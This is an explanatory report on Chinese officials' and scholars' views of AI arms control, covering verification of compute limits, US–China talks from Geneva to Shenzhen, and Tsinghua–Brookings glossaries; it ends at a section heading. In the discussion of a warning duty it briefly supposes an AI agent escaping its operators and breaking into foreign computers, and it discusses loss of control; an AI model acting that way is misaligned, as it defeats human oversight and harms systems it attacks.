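# Chinese officials and scholars on AI arms control, verification and negotiating with the United States

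## Background: what an AI agreement would have to check, and who speaks for China

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the possession, building or use of a weapon or a dangerous technology. Governments have negotiated such limits on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons. Chinese officials and scholars have also discussed limits on artificial intelligence, partly in talks with Americans, and the presidents of both countries have taken up the subject. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Neither step limits what either country may build.

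A real limit would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is complying. A state can monitor the other side from outside with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. It can also ask for intrusive verification, which requires access to the other side's sites, equipment or records. Disputes over intrusive verification have blocked agreements before. Daley describes one case in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit sites, where they could also have spied. The treaty that the two sides signed later that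 year did not cover underground tests.

Some agreements avoid the problem because they don't limit either side's capabilities. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline between capitals or a promise to announce missile launches beforehand, instead lower the risk of misunderstanding.

### A rule of conduct, a warning duty and a limit on capability

A US–China agreement on AI could mean a rule about how AI is used, a duty to warn, or a cap on what each side may build. These need very different amounts of checking.

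In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. This gives the two countries a rule of conduct on human control, the principle that a person and not an AI system makes a given decision, but it covers only that one decision. To check it, an observer would have to trace a launch order from the sensors that report an attack to the officer who acts on the report, and find out what software is involved along the way. This can't be seen from outside, since a missile silo looks the same whether a person or an AI system gives the order. An inspector inside the command system might be able to tell, but would also learn who holds launch authority, how long an order takes and where an enemy could interrupt it, and no nuclear state is likely to show a rival that. Even then, the inspection would prove little, because the software could be changed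 the next day. The pledge therefore depends on each government's own reasons for keeping it, which in this case are probably strong.

A warning duty obliges a government to tell the other side when something has gone wrong, for instance when an AI agent escapes its operators' control and breaks into computers abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, but that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The government where an incident happens depends on its own companies to report it, and the other government sees only the warnings that arrive. If none arrives, either nothing happened or somebody hid it. A breach of the duty would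 come to light later, if at all, through a leak, an intelligence report or damage in the receiving country. A useful warning also describes a weakness in a model or a network, and the more detail it contains, the more it helps the receiver protect itself or exploit that weakness.

A limit on capability would cap the computing power a country may gather, or the amount it may use to train a single model. Proposals usually measure training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four drafts. The strictest would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive would set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the checking into three jobs: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, tracing every new chip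 from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They judge the first two feasible today because very few companies make advanced AI chips, their memory and the machines that print them. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

Inspectors would monitor compliance, helped by satellites and on-site equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists cameras in data centres, documents from the data centres' suppliers, and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency. These methods would reveal much more than compliance. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and Daley points out that a monitor checking one training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites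 do national-security work.

### One data centre, seen from outside

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how far an outside observer can get. Suppose a site holds 100,000 AI chips and each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included. The site then draws

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW.

The assumption is in the right range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, draw about 130 megawatts. A load of that size needs large transmission lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) notes that publicly available satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants with comparable needs. An American satellite could find the site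 in China, or a Chinese satellite a similar one in Texas, without anyone's permission.

The same 140 megawatts could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, so that figure alone does not show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think measurements of power draw may allow a monitor to tell AI development from everyday use. The monitor would probably need the cooperation of the site or its electricity supplier, and the measurements would still not show what sort of model was being trained.

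Now let the owner spread the chips over fourteen sites of 10 megawatts, with about 7,100 chips in each. Ten megawatts is roughly where satellite detection stops being dependable. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, describe how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks:

| AI chips at the site | Power | What shows from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
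| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Their threshold rests on a single open study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would help only somewhat, because the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, an estimate that is probably too low for China, and cryptocurrency mines and factories draw the same steady load. Splitting the chips among many small clusters would not necessarily spoil the training run, since Baker and colleagues report growing success with this kind of training. All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of even 100,000 chips, though they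 think it would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well see more than open researchers do, but how much more is not public.

### Can counting and capping work at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the whole approach rests on a category error. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Arms control, they argue, counts weapons and caps the count. AI is a general-purpose capability, and the same model can help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a protein, all in one day and "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and in their view neither inspections nor ceilings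 suit any of these. They add that China would sign and cheat while American law held American firms to the bargain, and that China, being behind, gains from anything that slows everyone down. They would have Washington and its allies deny China the inputs instead. (Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains the counting argument, as its two authors disclose, which has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

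They are surely right about the use of a finished model, since nobody can tell from a satellite whether it is writing briefs or phishing emails. Their argument is weaker on training. Training a frontier model takes countable quantities of chips and power, and their own remedy, denying China chips, depends on knowing where the chips go. They concede that the present export controls leak, but that is evidence about current enforcement, under rules that Chinese buyers never accepted. On cheating, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements and the precedents of Weimar-era and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but they give no instance of China breaking an arms control treaty.

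Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, makes a narrower case that holds despite much of this. Under the agreement Daley imagines, each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let monitors follow it. An undeclared run of that size would be a breach. Development would continue without a ceiling, but each government would get notice of what the other was about to attempt. Such a regime, in Daley's words, governs "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Monitors would not need to know what a model will be used for, only that a very large run is under way, which is a fairly visible industrial event.

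Daley acknowledges weaknesses in the scheme. Training is becoming a less reliable proxy for a model's abilities, because models now gain abilities from extra computing at the time of use, with no new training run to declare. Better monitoring tools are also better spying tools, so the inspected side restricts access, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the resulting doubt to demand more access than before. How much doubt is tolerable is a political judgment, as it was in the dispute over three inspections or seven. The scheme also assumes that both governments value warning more than surprise. A country that believes a lead in AI will be decisive and lasting has little reason to give notice, while the country behind has strong reason to ask for it. Daley's view on this point is close to Dodge and Hochberg's, and these incentives matter more to the prospects of an agreement than the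 detection limit of any satellite.

### Who speaks for China

Many people in China make statements about AI, but Xi Jinping is one of the few who can commit the state. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's statements are short and general, and lower officials repeat them and add detail with less authority. In July 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, described China's diplomacy to reporters in Shanghai as carrying out an initiative of Xi's, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

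The foreign ministry usually speaks for China abroad. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within the ministry, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, although the ministry's North America department led the Chinese team at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The commerce ministry is also involved because the 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side when Chinese and US teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said the dialogue was part of the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

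Asia Society's 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither ministry has the authority to align the military, the security services and the economic planners. The bodies with more power over AI within China focus on domestic matters. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers and tests AI models, has direct access to Xi through his chief of staff, Cai Qi, but little experience with foreign officials. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, apparently coordinates AI policy across ministries, though the government has never announced this role. Sheehan observes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack both the experience and the desire to talk. He Lifeng, a Politburo member who once ran the planning agency, is a partial exception.

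The People's Liberation Army has its own channel for assessing new technology. Since 2018, a science commission under the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, has run local teams that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses. According to Asia Society, their assessments go to higher levels without passing through the civilian ministries. Sheehan's list of the Chinese bodies at Geneva includes no military one. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, China's foreign ministry made the Chinese announcement in a one-page statement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026), called the statement "light on details". A Chinese diplomat's promise about military AI therefore doesn't establish what the army has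 accepted.

University and state think tanks advise on policy and explain it. The foreign ministry relies on them for expertise it lacks, above all on Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Its dean, Xue Lan, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and its honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Experts like these publish their views and take part in Track II dialogue, which consists of unofficial talks among scholars and retired officials who do not speak for their governments. Official talks are known as Track I. One scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina in 2026 wanted the official dialogue to take up incident reporting and red lines in nuclear command, and warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. Such statements are informed opinion that may resemble the official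 position, but they are not negotiating offers.

Individual scientists are even further from power. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI. Asia Society notes that none of the scientists in this network has formal authority to negotiate, but that a government channel would probably have to draw its working-level expertise from them.

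### How far to trust the evidence

Government texts and readouts (a government's own account of a meeting) are good evidence of what China's leaders are willing to have quoted back at them, but poor evidence of what they would accept in a negotiation. Silence on inspections could mean that China refuses them or merely that nobody has asked. A statement's weight also depends on the speaker's rank and the outlet that publishes it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes how the analysts Alice Miller and Michael Swaine sort Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. State ownership alone does not put a newspaper in the top group. A readout also needs to be compared with the other government's account. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese government listed an AI dialogue among the formal results, but according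 to Asia Society, Washington had issued no parallel statement weeks later.

Unofficial talks, such as those between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, are far more detailed than any official text. They show which ideas well-connected Chinese experts think worth discussing with Americans. But the participants are selected, they know officials at home may read what they say, and their agreement does not commit the state to anything.

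Past behaviour is the hardest of the three to fake, because admitting or refusing an inspector has consequences. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, a guide to reading open sources, lists the track record among its main categories of evidence and cautions that each has problems. For AI, the track record is indirect evidence, because China's experience of inspection comes from nuclear and chemical treaties, whereas foreign inspectors in a data centre might see many commercial secrets. Still, China's past treatment of inspectors deserves more weight than anything its diplomats or professors have said about AI when judging whether its government would accept intrusive checks.

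## What the Chinese government has published and agreed with Washington

Xi Jinping announced China's main proposal for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. Ambassador Zhang then asked the UN Secretary-General, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Most of the text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), concerns development, data and equal access to AI. Only one sentence covers military AI. In it, the ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and applying the technology, but doesn't name any weapon or use they should give up.

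The ministry makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control. It says they should also build systems that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", and it calls for a testing system that sorts AI by level of risk. These measures are the closest the Initiative comes to verification, but they read as a plan for domestic regulation, with companies answering to their own authorities. Nothing in them would let one state check another. Governments would exchange information and share good practice, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

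Two other clauses are relevant to what China might later accept. The ministry opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. This is obviously aimed at American export controls on chips, which the Biden administration had tightened on 17 October 2023, the day the forum opened. A cap on computing power would work by controlling the same chips, so Beijing would probably want proof that the cap restricted American companies as much as Chinese ones. The ministry also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries. It describes the institution's work as coordination and does not mention inspectors.

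### The 2025 white paper

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's fullest recent account of its position. Rust (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists' China analyst, wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that it was China's first white paper on the subject since 2005 and might disappoint readers hoping for more detail about the country's nuclear arsenal and strategic thinking.

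The passage on military AI is firmer than the 2023 Initiative. The government says that human beings must bear ultimate responsibility, all "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, and military AI must comply with international humanitarian law. It wants a universal framework, negotiated under the UN. It declares in a single sentence that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in its armed forces. The paper describes quality control, risk response and ethics training, all of which China would run for itself, and does not mention verification.

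The rest of the document has a good deal about verification:

| Subject | What the Chinese government says about checking |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear disarmament | Countries with the largest arsenals should cut them in a verifiable and legally binding way |
| Nuclear tests | China supports the test ban treaty's verification system and hosts certified monitoring stations |
| Fissile material for weapons | A future treaty should be internationally verifiable |
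| Biological weapons | States should negotiate a binding protocol with an "effective verification mechanism" |
| Chemical weapons | China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites |
| Military AI | Nothing |

The lack of an AI treaty does not fully explain the drafters' silence on verifying AI limits, because China asks for a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The silence is still only weak evidence of a refusal, since the drafters were describing general principles for a field in which no government had proposed a verifiable limit.

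Other passages suggest how Beijing might respond to a proposal for AI inspections. On nuclear weapons, the government holds that each country should decide voluntarily what to reveal, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. This reflects a long-standing preference for declarations over inspections. On cyberspace, the government claims jurisdiction over the information infrastructure and data on its territory, and a right to protect them from theft. A Chinese negotiator could use that claim to argue against letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, although a state can admit inspectors without giving up jurisdiction, as China does at its chemical plants.

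### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold the first official US–China talks on AI. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued separate accounts. In these, the US expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China, and China protested against US restrictions on its AI industry. The talks produced no joint text, and no second round followed under Biden.

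Six months later, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently, which is close to the wording of China's 2023 Initiative. The Chinese government's account also included the nuclear commitment, so Beijing cannot easily dismiss it as an American interpretation. Participants in unofficial talks between experts have since claimed some credit for the wording.

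Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day. In the transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he called the Lima statement the first of its kind by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces", though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. Asked whether this was arms control, Sullivan said the statement belonged to nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, whereas arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

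One reporter asked what had changed since China recently declined to join a declaration in Seoul that also dealt with AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one. This suggests that China may accept a principle from Washington in leader-to-leader talks after declining to endorse it in a larger forum that it did not organise. But this is only one case, and the Seoul text covered far more than nuclear weapons.

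The Lima sentence uses the terms "human control" and "the decision to use", which neither government defined. An AI system could fuse radar and satellite data, report incoming missiles and rank the possible replies, and a leader with eight minutes to decide could pick the first option. This would satisfy the commitment because a human made the decision, even though the system may have determined the outcome. The commitment does not cover early warning or targeting, where militaries have the most to gain from AI. China's white paper reports work on early warning, command and control, and rapid response for its nuclear forces, but does not specify what part AI plays.

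The Lima statement has no legal force. It appears in two readouts, not in a treaty, and there is no provision for checking compliance. When a reporter asked whether there were any assurances that Donald Trump would implement it, Sullivan said there were none and that the incoming administration would make its own decisions. The 2025 white paper does not repeat the statement, although its general demand for human control over weapons would cover it.

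### Back to the table in 2026

At first, only the Chinese government listed an AI dialogue among the results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. By early September, Reuters was reporting preparations for talks led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a summary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, 2026). These would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term. When a reporter asked for confirmation, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication.

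The New York exchange of 20 September took place during the trade consultations, 28 months after Geneva. Xinhua gave it one sentence, the last in a report otherwise about economics. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng. All three have real access to their presidents, which the diplomats at Geneva may not have had. But they mainly handle tariffs, and the published accounts give no indication that anyone present was responsible for nuclear command or military AI.

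Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. The American text is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's version:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
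| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The substance matches almost word for word, so officials had evidently negotiated a common text. The one conspicuous difference is the term "super intelligence," which the Trump administration uses for AI in general and Beijing's text does not use. The White House announced that both countries would use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The difference has no practical effect for now, but it could matter later because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems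 far more capable than people, and a treaty about those would cover much less than a treaty about AI.

Chinese officials remained guarded after the visit. On 28 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the government dialogue and also referred to the UN's central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, also of the foreign ministry, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it. The financial news service 华尔街见闻 carried the exchange under the title *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

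Treasury Secretary Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods is a confidence-building measure. It would not let either government verify that the other had run the tests, but it could give their experts a shared vocabulary that any later verification scheme would need.

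### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the rule from that interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

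The three versions set different rules. If a commander orders an attack by a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the third version permits it because a human launched the operation, while the first, taken literally, forbids it. All three cover more than the Lima agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has defined "major".

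The Chinese readout contains none of this. Xinhua reports only Xi's general call to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the official English, the same phrase appears in the 2023 Initiative, where it describes the duties of AI developers. Xi may have meant more by it when speaking to Trump, but the published wording gives no indication that China accepted anything new. The remarks that Xinhua attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

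The gap has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the military rule in conversation while officials left it out of the readout, perhaps because nobody had settled the wording. Or Bessent, promoting the results of the president's trip, may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. Disagreement over substance seems an unlikely reason for the omission, because Chinese policy in the white paper is compatible with all but the broadest reading of Bessent's rule. But Lima showed that Beijing will publish a sentence about weapons and human control once it has agreed to one. Until Beijing publishes the rule Bessent described, the Shenzhen understanding is an American report of a Chinese commitment and deserves less weight than the Lima agreement.

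China does not appear to have confirmed the understanding since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI exchange due in November took place. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as that exchange, or the working-level talks may have been delayed. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

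### Competition in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had been a way around the earlier controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives its effective date as 19 November, the day of the summit. Treasury Secretary Bessent saw no contradiction between the rule and the summit. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

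Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked on the 16th whether it would affect the summit, Mao Ning repeated China's objection to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive small circles", again close to the 2023 Initiative, and said that the two sides remained in touch about the meeting (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). Beijing evidently did not see either measure as a reason to call off the talks, but Chinese negotiators are likely to bring up chips whenever Americans bring up safety, as they did in Geneva.

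The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules for AI. China wants the UN to do it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Trump is hesitant about limits of any kind, and said at the September 2026 summit that new guardrails might make America lose its lead, according to The Straits Times. Bilateral talks are therefore the only forum both governments currently accept, and in those talks the United States has so far asked for warnings and shared practices, not a verifiable cap.

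### The incident channel and the older hotlines

The most concrete promise of 2026 is the channel for warning of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz observed in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give, and Bessent did not settle either point in his November speech. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

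The American experience with hotlines to Beijing is less encouraging. The two governments agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy officials and maritime safety officials. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. Beijing declined, saying later that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The equipment worked, but China made the conversation depend on the state of the relationship, at the moment when the Americans thought they needed it most. Military contacts resumed only after the Woodside summit,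 and at Lima both presidents welcomed their return.

An AI channel could fail for a different reason than the one in the balloon incident, when everyone could see the balloon but nobody in Beijing would pick up. An AI incident may be visible only to the government that ought to report it, and calling would mean admitting a failure by its own companies or army. China does give notice when it chooses to. It has an agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches, and in September 2024 it told several countries in advance that it was about to fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. But announcing a planned test is much less embarrassing than reporting an escaped AI model, so Chinese officials would be tempted to wait until they knew more, as would American officials.

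The channel would be more likely to work if the two governments wrote down which events require a call, named the office that must answer at any hour, and tested the line regularly. They would also need to keep it separate from their other disputes. So far the same negotiators have handled both AI and trade, and Trump and Xi have put off deciding the future of the tariff truce, among other matters, until Miami.

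## What Chinese scholars say in unofficial talks

Among the Track II talks on AI, those between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have the longest written record. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, said in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the talks began with a request from Brookings. After a conference session on AI in July 2019, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, the former diplomat who chaired CISS, whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general, launched the talks in October 2019.

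The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and held a twelfth round in Munich that February, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams meet in neutral countries, and met online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names as funders the Berggruen Institute and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation.

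Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon for part of Biden's term, was leading the American team by 2025. The Chinese team is mostly academics, but it has military links. The 14 people who wrote its first glossary included two from the army's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. CISS also does research for government ministries, including the foreign ministry. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that both think tanks invited official observers and sent their governments summary reports. Beijing therefore learns what the Chinese participants say, so their statements are a poor guide to private doubts.

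For the first few years the teams published nothing. They exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, partly because a government that thinks its rival is ignorant of the dangers may see no point in being careful itself. They also ran war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios so that nobody could tell whether an accident had happened to China or the United States. In later games, Chinese and American experts played on the same team.

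### Two glossaries

The teams kept finding that they used the same words for different things, so each wrote a glossary. Xiao and Zhu report a consensus on 25 terms. This can't mean agreed definitions, because the two sides published separate ones and Brookings says they were not looking for a common text. The American version is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since expanded. The Chinese definitions below come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

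| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it | Either acceptable or unacceptable. An unacceptable one is lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human prediction |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | People cannot effectively oversee the system, or it fails to pursue the goals they intended |
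| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can clearly understand how the system works, but this must not harm national interests |

The first row matters most for arms control. A drone that searches for tanks, picks one and attacks it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, even if the soldier who launched it can call it back at any time. The Chinese experts would probably class the same drone as acceptable and regulate it, because a person can stop it. They took their categories from a working paper that their government submitted to the UN in 2022. A treaty against "autonomous weapons" would thus cover the drone as Americans read it, while a ban on China's unacceptable category would cover only a weapon with all five faults, which few commanders would want. The American definition does not imply a ban, since the Pentagon permits such weapons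 after senior review. The Chinese test also has the same weakness as the Lima pledge, because the drone's owner could change the software after an inspection.

The difference between the Chinese and American definitions of loss of control matters for the planned incident channel. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, counts it as loss of control when terrorists learn from an AI model how to make biological or nuclear weapons. The American definition probably doesn't cover this, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Unless the governments agree on whether such cases count, one could expect a warning that the other didn't think it had to give.

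### Did the talks produce the Lima statement?

In April 2024 Brookings published a list of points the teams had agreed on. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with the laws of war, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. They also agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be accountable for it. Seven months later, Biden and Xi affirmed much the same nuclear principle in Lima.

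Participants have drawn the connection themselves. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl listed human control of nuclear launches among the dialogue's points of agreement and said the team was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the glossary with the progress. That is hard to believe, because the teams had published their nuclear point before the glossaries came out in August 2024, and neither glossary has an entry on nuclear command. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the CISS report that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. The claim is plausible, because both governments had observers at the dialogue or received reports from it, but all the testimony for it comes from people who run, fund or attend the talks.

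Evidence from outside the unofficial dialogue suggests that official channels contributed to the presidents' understanding on AI. In October 2022, while Kahl was still at the Pentagon, the Biden administration's nuclear posture review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, so the American experts were at least partly presenting their own government's policy. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge. The White House readout from Lima described the presidents' understanding as building on the official dialogue and on UN resolutions. An analysis in the newsletter aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, also credits the official talks in Geneva.

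Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, recalls a less successful unofficial effort, a 2021 report by a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government adopted its recommendations as policy. The Tsinghua–Brookings talks may well have made a sentence on nuclear weapons easier for Beijing to accept by showing that its own experts, some of them from military universities, would accept one. No published source shows that an official took the wording from the talks.

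### Proposals that stop short of inspection

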